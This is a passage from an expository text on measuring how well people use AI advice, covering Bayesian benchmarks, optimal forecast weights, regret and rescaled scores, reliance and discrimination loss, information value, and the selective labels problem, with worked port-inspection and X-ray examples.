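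Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a more extreme example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and a system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If either one reports the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%, considering that report alone. If both report it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. Amin et al. conclude that a system used as an adviser should be valued by how much it lowers the expected loss, given what the person already knows. The system's accuracy alone can overstate or understate that value.

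### How far people fall short

The signal-detection benchmark requires only the system's error rates, the base rate, the costs and the person's unaided d′. Researchers can therefore calculate how well a participant could have done and compare that with the participant's actual score.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 people. Participants saw images made of blue and orange dots, split about 52 to 48, and had to say which colour was more common. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with the help of a system that was right 93% of the time, and they were told how accurate it was. They learned the correct answer after every image.

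Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the system. They would have scored 93% by copying the system without looking at the images. According to the supplement's formulas, someone who gets 84% alone could score about 95% at best with the system, so participants achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

In two of the experiments, the system also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have used this number to decide when to override the system, for example by deferring to it only when the number was high. But they did no better with the number than without it. In the third experiment, awarding points for correct answers also made no clear difference.

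Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley found that the data fitted equally well if each person resolved disagreements by deferring to the system at a fixed rate, regardless of how strong the evidence was. They thought this less plausible because people's rates would have to be spread evenly between never and always. The two explanations call for different training. Someone who shifts the cutoff too little still overrides the system mostly when confident and only needs to trust it more, whereas someone who defers at a fixed rate also needs to learn which cases to override.

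In a follow-up study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people systems that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% systems improved people's judgments, and the 60% system did not. But people came close to the best possible score only with the 60% system, and fell further short of it with the other two.

A fixed habit is enough to produce this pattern. Take the inspector with a d′ of 1, and suppose that the inspector always moves the cutoff by 0.8, however good the system is:

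| System is right | Ideal shift | Best possible score | Score with a shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| 96% | 3.18 | 96.0% | 88.2% |

The inspector loses 1 point with the worst system and almost 8 with the best. Even perfect use of the 60% system adds little to the 69% the inspector scores alone, which may be why Bartlett and McCarley found no improvement with that system.

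The formula also implies that people should rely more on the system when the task is harder, because a smaller d′ requires a larger shift. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a test of both predictions with 127 people. Each person worked at one level of difficulty, with a system of one level of reliability. Performance was below the best possible level in every condition, and the gap was largest with the most reliable system and with the hardest task.

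A team with an excellent system can have better results than a team with a mediocre one and still have a larger expected loss. An evaluator who wants to know how well people use the system should therefore compare each team with its own benchmark rather than with other teams.

### Misjudging the better option, or knowingly taking the worse one

A large expected loss doesn't show why the person chose badly. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, in which people misjudge how good the options are, from action errors, in which they know which option has the higher expected value and take the other one. (They add recognition errors, in which people don't realise they have a choice at all.)

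Suppose two officers each open a flagged container with no private reason to do so. One believes that half of all flagged containers hold contraband. The other knows the figure is 31%, but expects to get in trouble if a flagged container they let through turns out to have held contraband. Each has an expected loss of 0.07. Explaining the flag's predictive value would help the first officer, but the second would respond only to a change in how the port treats mistakes.

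*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked at 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and said whether a soldier was hidden in it. After each answer, they saw the system's answer. At the end, they could earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether their own answers or the system's would count. Among students who had just learned that the system had made far fewer errors than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

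This looks like an action error, because the students had the figures in front of them. But in one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants, asked for their reasons, said they trusted the system less than they trusted themselves. If they doubted the figures, they made an appraisal error. The researchers could have checked this by asking the students, before they chose, which set of answers they expected to earn more.

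The benchmark also casts doubt on some evidence that people rely on systems too much. In a related experiment, participants saw the system's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the system was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as overreliance. But the ideal inspector from the X-ray example errs 89% of the time when the system is wrong and 1% of the time when it is right. Anyone who uses a reliable system well will make most of their mistakes on the cases the system gets wrong, so the difference between the two error rates is not evidence of overreliance.

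Hullman and colleagues divide the path to a bad choice more finely, into four places where value can be lost. At the port, they would look like this:

- The officer starts from the wrong base rate. Someone who thinks that 10% of containers hold contraband would put the chance for a flagged one at 49% and open it.
- The officer misreads the suggestion, for instance by overlooking the flag.
- The officer has the right figures but combines them wrongly, as when someone takes the 90% accuracy for the predictive value.
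- The officer reaches the right probability but doesn't choose the better option.

The first three would lead to appraisal errors. The last includes action errors, but also lapses such as pressing the wrong button when tired.

### The best weight on a numerical estimate

When the decision is a number, such as a sales forecast, the person can go part of the way towards the advice. The best distance depends on how large the person's errors are, how large the system's are, and how often both err in the same direction. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the solution to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969, and *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives it step by step. If neither source is systematically too high or too low, the weight on the system that minimises the average squared error is

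*w* = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₛ) / (σₚ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₚσₛ),

where σₚ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the person's and the system's errors and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose the person's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the system's have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the system's forecast is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The person's forecast is much less accurate, but it still improves the combined forecast because its errors partly cancel the system's. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is (4 − 1) / (5 − 2) = 1, and the person should adopt the advice. At higher correlations the weight exceeds 1, because when the person's forecast is above the system's, both are probably too high, and the person's final forecast should be below the system's.

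Using a weight other than the best one increases the expected squared error by the squared difference between the two weights, multiplied by the formula's denominator. In the uncorrelated case, a person who weights both estimates equally, using 0.5 instead of 0.8, adds 0.3² × 5 = 0.45 to the minimum average squared error of 0.8. The total of 1.25 is worse than the system's own 1.0.

People put weights of about this size on advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that participants in a forecasting experiment, when they saw one source at a time, gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.55 to a human expert. These figures depend on the method; measured as weight of advice, they were 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. None of these figures is too low or too high in itself. For example, a weight of 0.5 is right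 if the person and the source are equally accurate, whatever the correlation between their errors.

### Where the accuracy figure comes from

The calculations so far assume that the system's error rates are known. In practice, those rates have to be estimated without knowing the correct answers.

The soundest source, as described earlier, is a random sample of checked cases. Suppose the port opens 300 randomly chosen flagged containers and finds contraband in 93 of them. The estimate is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 36%. Opening becomes worthwhile at 33%, which is inside that interval, so the port can't tell which choice is better without a sample of about 1,400 containers. The smaller sample is still enough to rule out a large loss from either choice. At 26%, an officer who opens a flagged container loses an expected 0.22 units, and at 36%, an officer who lets it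 through loses an expected 0.08. The sample is too small to justify criticising anyone for either choice, but it shows that the 1.7-unit error in the earlier miscalculation did not exist.

Sometimes no amount of checking can establish the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists and a system on chest X-rays, but most of the conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors perform it only on selected patients. They therefore measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, which they said was not ground truth. A system that shares the specialists' mistakes would appear more accurate than it is. A later section covers such panels and ways to estimate accuracy from how often several sources agree.

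Even a correct figure may not apply to new cases. If the port's system moved to Calais, where about 0.4% of lorries carried hidden people, and kept the same error rates, 3% of its flags would be right instead of 31%. Evaluators should therefore carry over the error rates and recalculate the predictive value with the local base rate. The error rates can change too. von Felten and colleagues point out that a system trained on records from a dengue outbreak may overdiagnose dengue once the outbreak ends and miss colds and flu.

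In some of the studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed, experimenters told participants how accurate the system had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was higher or lower. Participants who also learned the correct answers as they went had two conflicting figures for the system's accuracy. A participant who believed the instructions and one who believed their own experience could both be acting sensibly, yet the benchmark would penalize at least one of them.

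### Shared evidence and private information

When a person has their own evidence, the benchmark also depends on whether the system has already used it. Suppose an officer finds that the importer of a flagged container has no traceable address, and that this is twice as common for contraband as for clean shipments. If the system didn't use the address, the odds of contraband double and the probability rises from 31% to 47%. The expected loss from letting the container through is now 1.42, so the officer should open it. But a missing address raises the risk score in the American system. If it already contributed to the flag, the probability is still about 31%, and an officer who opens the container because of the address has counted the same fact twice.

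Amin and colleagues show that double counting can make good advice harmful. For example, suppose a person's estimate is the average of four independent clues, each with an error variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 0.25. The system's estimate is the average of two of the same clues. If the person treats it as new information, those two clues get twice the weight of the others, and the variance rises to 0.28. The best weight for this person to put on the advice is zero, although the system is a reasonable source for someone who has no clues of their own.

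Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays under realistic conditions, with and without a system's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when they were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. In the account that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Agarwal et al. show that giving the predictions too little weight could not have done harm on its own, so the harm came from treating them as independent.

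How much a person should rely on a system depends partly on how often both are wrong about the same cases. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, a person is right in 70% of cases and a system in 80%. If their errors are independent, the system is right in 63% of their disagreements. If both are wrong in 15% of all cases, instead of the 6% that independence implies, the system is right in 75% of their disagreements. The person should then defer more often, though neither accuracy has changed. Berger and colleagues' model of advice acceptance assumes independent errors for simplicity. To check that assumption, an evaluator needs cases in which the person answered alone and somebody later established the correct answer.

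The opposite problem arises when the decision-maker has information that the evaluator lacks. In the same experiment, the radiologists read some of the X-rays with the patient's clinical history, which the system did not have, and the history did improve their accuracy. An evaluator who calculates the benchmark from the X-ray and the system's prediction alone would count some of their best decisions as errors. At the port, such an evaluator would count 0.07 against the officer for opening the container with the untraceable importer, even though opening it was better by 0.42. The remedy is to have people record their reasons before they learn the result, and then to estimate how much the evidence they cite should have changed the probability.

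These grounds don't excuse every override, however. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with a system's help, and sometimes had useful information that the system lacked. They tended to give the system's forecasts the same weight whether or not they had such information, so they relied on them too much when they had it and too little when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants could see which factors the system had taken into account, and their error fell by 25%. An officer also needs to know what the system has already taken into account, to avoid counting the missing address twice.

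### Payoffs the person was never told

A benchmark is fair only to people who could have reached it. For that, Hullman and colleagues require a well-defined decision problem, in which the person knows the possible states of the world, the available choices, the payoff for each choice in each state, and enough about how the suggestions relate to the states to work out the probabilities. A set of past cases that shows the system's suggestions next to the correct answers can satisfy the last condition without instruction in statistics.

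Ten of the 39 studies met this standard. Seven met it for all participants, and three met it for only some of the groups they compared, so in those three a difference between groups could reflect what the researchers had told each group. In 14 of the 39 studies, participants earned the same whatever they answered. Others rewarded participants according to one set of payoffs but judged them by accuracy alone, as if 100% were attainable, which it rarely is when the evidence is uncertain.

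People are most often told the system's accuracy, but that isn't enough to work out its predictive value, the share of its flags that are right. An officer who knows that the system is 90% accurate and that 5% of containers hold contraband still can't calculate it. A system that caught only a quarter of the contraband could have the same accuracy, but 16% of its flags would be right instead of 31%.

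Payoffs are harder to supply because many organisations have never written them down. If nobody has told the port's officers how bad it is to miss contraband, an officer may assume it costs 4 units. Under that assumption, letting a flagged container through has an expected cost of 1.24 units, so the officer should open it. An evaluator who assumes a cost of 3 would record a loss, even though the officer reasoned correctly from a different guess.

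In that situation the evaluator can check how much the verdict depends on the payoffs. For an officer without private information, opening a flagged container is the better choice if a miss costs more than 3.24 times as much as an inspection, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. Opening an unflagged container is better only if a miss costs more than 115 times as much. An officer who often opens unflagged containers and can give no reason for picking them is therefore making a mistake under almost any payoffs the port might adopt.

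## Comparing the achieved outcome with the best possible one

An officer's expected loss on one container is the value of the best choice minus the value of the choice the officer made. An evaluator can score a month of decisions the same way, by subtracting the payoff the officer achieved from the best possible payoff. This difference, called the officer's regret, depends on how the evaluator defines "best possible", and researchers use at least three definitions.

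### Three meanings of "best possible"

Consider again the person who forecasts sales with a system's help. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the system's have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the score is the average squared error, so that lower is better, the best possible score could be any of these:

- In hindsight, the best forecast is the actual sales figure, with an error of 0.
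- Given the information available at the time, the best forecast puts a weight of 0.8 on the system's estimate and has an average squared error of 0.8.
- For someone who may only choose between the two estimates, the best policy is to take the system's every time, which gives 1.0.

A person who splits the difference scores 1.25. This is 1.25 worse than the best choice in hindsight, 0.45 worse than the best use of the information, and 0.25 worse than always taking the system's estimate.

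Hindsight is the strictest standard. Someone who knew what was in every container would open only the 50 in 1,000 that hold contraband, for a total loss of 50 units. An officer who makes perfect use of the flag and of independent evidence incurs a loss of 120. If a real officer's loss is 135, the regret relative to hindsight is 85 units, but nobody with the officer's information could have avoided 70 of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

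One advantage of hindsight is that the evaluator doesn't need to know what the officer knew. If the officer had paid 55 units, the evaluator could stop there, because the officer couldn't have done much better by any standard.

Limiting people to either their own answer or the system's matters little when there are only two options, because their answers cover both whenever they disagree. With more options, the limit can exclude the best choice. Suppose a person answers A to a multiple-choice question, the system suggests B, and a careful look at both arguments points to C. An ideal decision-maker who may only pick A or B will miss C, so a real person who picks it can beat the "ideal" one. Deadlines can further limit what people can achieve, as a later section explains.

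### Regret, ratios and rescaled scores

Suppose a team averages 60 points per decision, the best possible average is 100, and the baseline is 50. The evaluator could report the regret, the ratio of the achieved score to the best one, or a rescaled score that sets the baseline to 0 and the best score to 1:

rescaled score = (achieved − baseline) / (best − baseline).

Now suppose the organisation adds a fixed fee of 100 points to every payoff, whatever the team decides.

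| | Original payoffs | With 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 60 | 160 |
| Best possible | 100 | 200 |
| Baseline | 50 | 150 |
| Regret | 40 | 40 |
| Ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rescaled score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The team's ratio has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, although its decisions are exactly the same. A ratio is meaningful only if a payoff of zero is meaningful. At the port, where every payoff is a cost or zero, worse officers get higher ratios. The officer whose decisions cost 135 units when the best possible cost is 120 gets a ratio of −135 / −120 = 1.13. The rescaled score still works. The better of the two fixed policies, always relying on the officer's own judgment, costs 149, so the officer has achieved (149 − 135) / (149 − 120) = 48% of the possible gain over that policy.

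The fixed fee does not affect regret, but the choice of unit does. If the port counts in cents instead of euros, regret grows a hundredfold, while the rescaled score stays the same. Regret is therefore more useful within one organisation, where people know what a unit is worth, and the rescaled score for comparing different tasks.

The rescaled score can make a small shortfall look disastrous when the best possible score is close to the baseline, because it divides by the difference between them. For the earlier X-ray inspector with the 85% system, the best possible score is 85.5% and the baseline is 85%. With the fixed cutoff shift of 0.8, the inspector scores 82.5%, which is only 3 points below the best possible score, but the rescaled score is (82.5 − 85) / 0.5 = −5.

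Sampling error grows in the same way. If the evaluator measures the 82.5% on 400 bags, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points either side. On the rescaled measure, the interval runs from roughly −12 to 2. If the gap between baseline and benchmark were 10 points, the same sampling error would move the rescaled score by less than 0.4 either way.

If the baseline and the benchmark are equal, the score is undefined. This happens at the port when the officer has no evidence except the flag, because the best use of the flag is to ignore it. When the gap between them is small, the evaluator should report regret in its original units, together with the gap. A small gap also means that there is little to gain from having the person and the system work together.

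### Splitting the loss in two

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. Guo and colleagues, whose baseline and ideal decision-maker appeared in the first section, also split the missing payoff by cause. An earlier version of their paper, *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains the calculation, which requires each person to answer every case once before and once after seeing the system's suggestion.

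Suppose an inspector and a weaker system both judge 100 bags. They agree on 60 and are right about 48 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and how often the system is right depends on what is in the bag:

| Contents | Disagreements | System right | Ideal inspector accepts | Best inspector who accepts 25 | Real inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Toiletries | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
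| Electronics | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Tools | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Assume that nobody can tell good suggestions from bad ones within a row. The evaluator then works out four scores:

1. The baseline. Always following the system gives 48 + 22 = 70 correct answers, and always keeping the inspector's own answer gives 48 + 18 = 66. The better of the two is 0.70.
2. The benchmark. The ideal inspector follows the system on clothes and toiletries and overrides it on electronics and tools, which gives 48 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 8 = 80, or 0.80.
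3. The best score at the person's own reliance level. The real inspector accepts 25 of the 40 contradicting suggestions. Someone who had to accept 25, but could choose which, would start where the system has the largest advantage and work down. This gives 78 correct answers on average, or 0.78.
4. The observed score. The real inspector accepts 25 suggestions but picks them less well, and averages 72 correct answers, or 0.72.

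The largest possible gain over the baseline is 0.10. The inspector loses 0.02 of this, or 20%, by accepting too many suggestions. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Another 0.06, or 60%, is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong suggestions. The inspector gains the remaining 0.02, or 20%.

The excess acceptances account for only 2 of the 8 missing correct answers. The inspector would gain more from learning that the system is poor at electronics than from trusting it less overall, which is what a supervisor who saw only the acceptance rate might recommend.

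Counting accepted errors would also mislead the supervisor. On average, the real inspector accepts 9.5 wrong suggestions and rejects 6.5 correct ones, but even the ideal inspector accepts 3 wrong ones and rejects 5 correct ones. Measuring payoffs instead avoids this problem and gives a reliance loss of zero when the person and the system are both guessing, as in the earlier coin-tossing example.

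The percentages depend on the baseline. If the evaluator wants to know what the system adds for this inspector, the natural baseline is the inspector's own 0.66. Against that baseline, the same 72 correct answers are a gain of 6 out of 14 possible points, or 43%.

The split has limits too. Discrimination loss may arise because people misjudge the system or themselves, and the calculation doesn't separate these causes. Guo and colleagues also expect that measures to reduce one kind of loss will usually affect the other. For example, an inspector who learns about electronics will probably accept fewer suggestions overall. The method also doesn't suit numerical estimates, because the ideal decision-maker must pick one of two answers, while people making estimates can settle on something in between.

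### Three experiments scored again

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. They chart the scores without listing the values, but the order of the scores is enough to change how one interprets each experiment.

In the first, Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and found that people did better the more help they got. Guo and colleagues analysed the five versions in which participants saw the system's prediction, some with explanations or a statement of its accuracy. In all five, participants scored lower than they would have by always following the system, and the benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from doing so. Even the best score possible at the participants' own reliance level was below the baseline, so the reliance loss alone was more than 100% of the possible gain.

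Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and systems do better together. They also report that stating the system's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, and a similar reliance loss. But this is weak evidence for choosing between the two displays, because the losses are shares of a very small gap.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. With or without explanations, the teams scored higher than either the people or the system alone. Explanations raised scores when the system was right and lowered them when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirms that people accepted too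 many suggestions, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones, and the teams achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations would therefore have to help people recognise the questions the system gets wrong, since changing how much they trust it overall would achieve little.

In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, as a probability and as a yes or no. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the system's, and others saw the system's immediately. The original analysis found no clear difference between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found a smaller reliance loss among those who had answered first, and a slightly larger discrimination loss. This comparison needs some caution because the method normally requires an unaided answer, and participants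 who saw the system's prediction immediately didn't give one.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers. Much of that difference could come from the scoring rule, which scores both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error. A yes-or-no answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while an answer of 50% always earns 0.75. Anyone whose yes-or-no answers are right less than three quarters of the time would score higher by answering 50% to everything.

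### The records a benchmark needs

To calculate these scores, an evaluator needs to know how often each kind of case occurs with each combination of the person's answer, the system's answer and the correct answer (their joint distribution). The method therefore still needs ground truth, but only for a sample. If the port opens randomly chosen containers, as described earlier, its officers also have to record a first and a final answer for each one.

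Even a few hundred containers may not be enough. If the officer and the system disagree on 20% of containers, a sample of 300 gives 60 disagreements, which the evaluator must divide by type of cargo, importer and so on. With so few cases in each group, chance patterns look like real ones. If you sorted coin tosses into groups of three and "predicted" the majority result in each group after seeing it, you would be right 75% of the time, compared with about 54% for groups of 100.

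A benchmark fitted to few cases therefore comes out too high. Suppose the evaluator describes each of the 100 bags in such detail that no two are alike. The fitted ideal inspector then chooses the better of the two answers in hindsight for every bag and scores 48 + 40 = 88. The possible gain appears to be 18 points instead of 10, and the real inspector's share of it falls from 20% to 11%.

Guo and colleagues treat this fitted score as an upper limit and calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They choose the number of groups by checking the result on held-out data. Groups that are too broad hide useful differences. If the evaluator groups clothes with electronics and toiletries with tools, the system is right in 12 of 20 disagreements in the first group and 10 of 20 in the second, and the benchmark falls to the baseline of 70. Guo and colleagues used the upper limit for their main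 results on the three experiments, and the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

People may be unable to reach the benchmark even when it is estimated accurately. Amin and colleagues point out that perfect use of advice requires people to know how reliable the system is, how reliable they are themselves, and when they and the system tend to agree or disagree, which few people do. Such a benchmark can therefore fail the fairness condition of Hullman and colleagues.

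### What the person and the system each know

The same subtraction gives the value of a piece of information, which is the best payoff someone could achieve with it minus the best payoff without it. In the previous section's port example, the flag is worth nothing to someone who has no other evidence, but it is worth 29 units per 1,000 containers (149 − 120) to an officer who has some.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use this idea to find out what information people and systems could gain from each other. They reason that any information people use will show up in their decisions. To measure what a system adds, they train one model to predict the truth from people's decisions and another to predict it from those decisions plus the system's output. The system's added value is the difference between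 the best payoffs achievable with the two models. Swapping the roles gives the value people add to the system.

To test the measure, the researchers had 421 people each estimate the prices of 12 houses, alone and then with a system. Both systems had an average error of about 14%. One used six features of each house, including two disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only the four features that participants understood. By the measure, the first system could reduce people's errors by 4.6 percentage points beyond what their own estimates allowed, and the second by 2.0.

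The first system did help slightly more, reducing participants' average error by 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the second. The difference was larger, at 6.94 points against 5.31, when participants also saw highlights on the features that contributed information their own estimates lacked. With the first system, the reduction was 5.88 points with ordinary explanations and 5.96 with no explanation. The researchers had deliberately built the extra information into the first system, so the experiment shows that the measure can detect such a difference, but not how often differences of this size occur in practice.

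One reanalysis used a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The system's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the recorded information, while people's own answers contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their answers contained about 30%, so they left much of the predictions' value unused.

These percentages measure how much information an ideal analyst could extract from the answers, which may differ greatly from how good the answers are. Someone who called every genuine video fake and every fake video genuine would score zero for accuracy, but their answers would have the highest possible information value.

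Yes-or-no answers can also leave out some of what people know. An officer with independent evidence but no flag would open only about 5 containers in 1,000. If an analyst combined these answers with the flag, the lowest achievable loss would be about 147 units, compared with 120 using the officer's full evidence. An organisation that wants to know what its staff contribute should therefore ask them how suspicious they are of each container, as well as what they would do.

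*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to advice given in words. Its benchmark is the best decision someone could make from the advice as the model phrased it. The phrasing matters because a doctor can infer less from "this treatment may help" than from "this treatment helped 40% of similar patients", even if both sentences are based on the same data.

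Amin and colleagues connect the value of information to what people actually achieve. For squared error and some related measures, they prove that

actual improvement = value of the system's information to this person − penalty for using it imperfectly.

The person in the previous section's double-counting example averages four clues, which gives an estimate with a variance of 0.25. This time the system also averages four clues, two of which are the same as the person's. Averaging the six different clues they have between them would reduce the variance to 0.167. If the person treats the system as an independent source and averages the two estimates, the shared clues are counted twice and the variance is 0.188. The possible improvement was therefore 0.083, the penalty for double-counting is 0.021, and the actual improvement is 0.063 (figures are rounded).

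When the system adds nothing new, as in the original example, only the penalty remains. Amin and colleagues show that with a moderate overlap, a weak system can worsen such a person's decisions, a better one can improve them, and a very good one performs better without the person. A team's score can therefore change when the organisation updates its system, even if the person's habits stay the same.

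### Knowledge that wouldn't change the decision

A person may know something the system doesn't and still be unable to improve any decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) measure how much such knowledge can improve a decision using "boundary regret", the expected payoff lost by keeping the choice based on the system alone after the person's information has changed the probabilities. They give a computer-checked proof that average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the person.

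Suppose the importer has no traceable address in 20% of contraband shipments and 10% of clean ones, and the system didn't use the address. As before, if the address is missing, opening a flagged container is better than letting it through by 0.42 units. A traceable address lowers the probability of contraband from 31% to 28%, so the officer should still let the container through. About 13% of flagged containers have no traceable address, so looking it up is worth 0.13 × 0.42 = 0.055 units per flagged container. For an unflagged container, a missing address raises the probability from 0.9% to 1.7%, but the lookup is worth nothing because the officer would let the container through either way.

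Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using one model, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. They used three sets of payoffs:

| Payoffs | Treat when probability exceeds | Correlation between better prediction and decision value | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
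| A miss five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| A false alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. All three rows use the same radiologist readings and model predictions. When false alarms were the more serious mistake, the model rarely gave a probability near 5/6, so the radiologists could hardly ever change the decision. In 18 of the 25 pairings they could not change any decisions, and the −0.11 comes from the other seven.

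This matters when an organisation can have people review only some cases. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad and there was time to review 10% of the X-rays, choosing them by expected boundary regret added 0.088 correct decisions per X-ray. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most added 0.046, and choosing at random added 0.039. Choosing with perfect hindsight would have added 0.100. Under the payoffs that made false alarms worse, no method of choosing helped much.

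The results depend on good probability estimates. In some of the researchers' simulations, a systematic error in the probabilities made between 23% and 51% of worthless reviews look valuable. The X-rays had no independent ground truth, so Shah and colleagues used the majority verdict of the other four radiologists instead. A radiologist who was right when the others were wrong would therefore have counted as mistaken.

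Boundary regret also affects how to interpret the figures for fake videos. The 2025 analysis scored answers as probabilities, so any shift towards the truth had some value. A moderator who must either remove a video or leave it up benefits only from information that could change that choice. The shares of 65%, 15% and 30% might be quite different if they were calculated with the moderator's payoffs.

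### When nobody knows the perfect plan

In some tasks, an evaluator can count the achieved payoff exactly but cannot find the best possible one. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied one such task, a wildfire game, in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other burning tiles may spread fire to their neighbours at random. The payoff falls by one for every tile that catches fire. Each choice affects all the later ones, so the number of possible plans grows too fast to check them all.

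The system in this experiment rated the burning tiles and let the player choose only among those with ratings close to the best. The researchers varied how close the ratings had to be, from a setting that left the player almost no choice to one that allowed every burning tile. 1,600 people played 16,000 games. At the best setting, players scored 29.65% higher than people playing without support and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone.

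Both percentages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. The payoff is roughly the number of surviving tiles minus 100, so it counts losses. Suppose, for illustration, that people playing alone lose 40 tiles. An improvement of 29.65% means they lose about 28 with support. The number of surviving tiles then rises from 60 to 72, an improvement of only 20%.

The figures can also be read as rescaled scores, where the benchmark is a payoff of zero for a fire that never spreads. Supported players closed 29.65% of the gap between people alone and this benchmark, and 2.31% of the gap for the AI. No player can stop every fire from spreading, so the true best payoff is below zero and both gaps are smaller. Supported players must therefore have achieved more than 2.31% of the possible gain over the AI, but nobody knows how much more.

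Straitouri and colleagues also report regret relative to the best setting in their data, which falls towards zero as their search method is run over more games. Near-zero regret shows that the method finds a good way to restrict players' choices, but the players could still be far from the perfect plan. The experiment also covers only one simple game, and players could not choose a tile the system had excluded, whereas an officer at the port can override a flag.

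## Estimating the outcomes of choices that were not made

Calculating regret requires both the achieved payoff and the best possible one, but in many jobs the choice determines which payoffs anyone can observe. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them before trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the recorded outcomes (the labels) come only from the cases a decision-maker selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists the same problem in lending, admissions, hiring and healthcare.

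Cases with recorded outcomes may differ from the rest. Suppose a judge rules on 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 14 (20%) fail to return. If the 30 detained defendants would have failed to return at the same rate, 6 of them would have done so, and the judge detained the other 24 needlessly. But the judge presumably detained the people who looked most likely to flee, so the number who would have failed to return is probably higher than 6.

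Training a model on such records can make the problem worse. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a decision-maker accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them have good outcomes. A model retrained on those people becomes as extreme as its settings allow, because the records contain no counterexamples.

### What the record alone can establish

The evaluator can calculate bounds on the share of correct decisions without assuming anything about the detained defendants. The judge was right to release the 56 people who returned and wrong to release the 14 who didn't. The 30 detentions could all have been mistakes or all have been correct, so between 56% and 86% of the 100 decisions were correct.

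The range is 30 points wide because the judge detained 30% of the defendants. More cases of the same kind would not narrow it. More generally, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) state in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that if nothing restricts how the recorded cases were selected, any set of values for the missing outcomes fits the data.

Bounds this wide can still settle a comparison. Suppose a system also made a recommendation for each defendant:

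| | Released, failed to return | Released, returned | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| System would release | 6 | 54 | 4 |
| System would detain | 8 | 2 | 26 |

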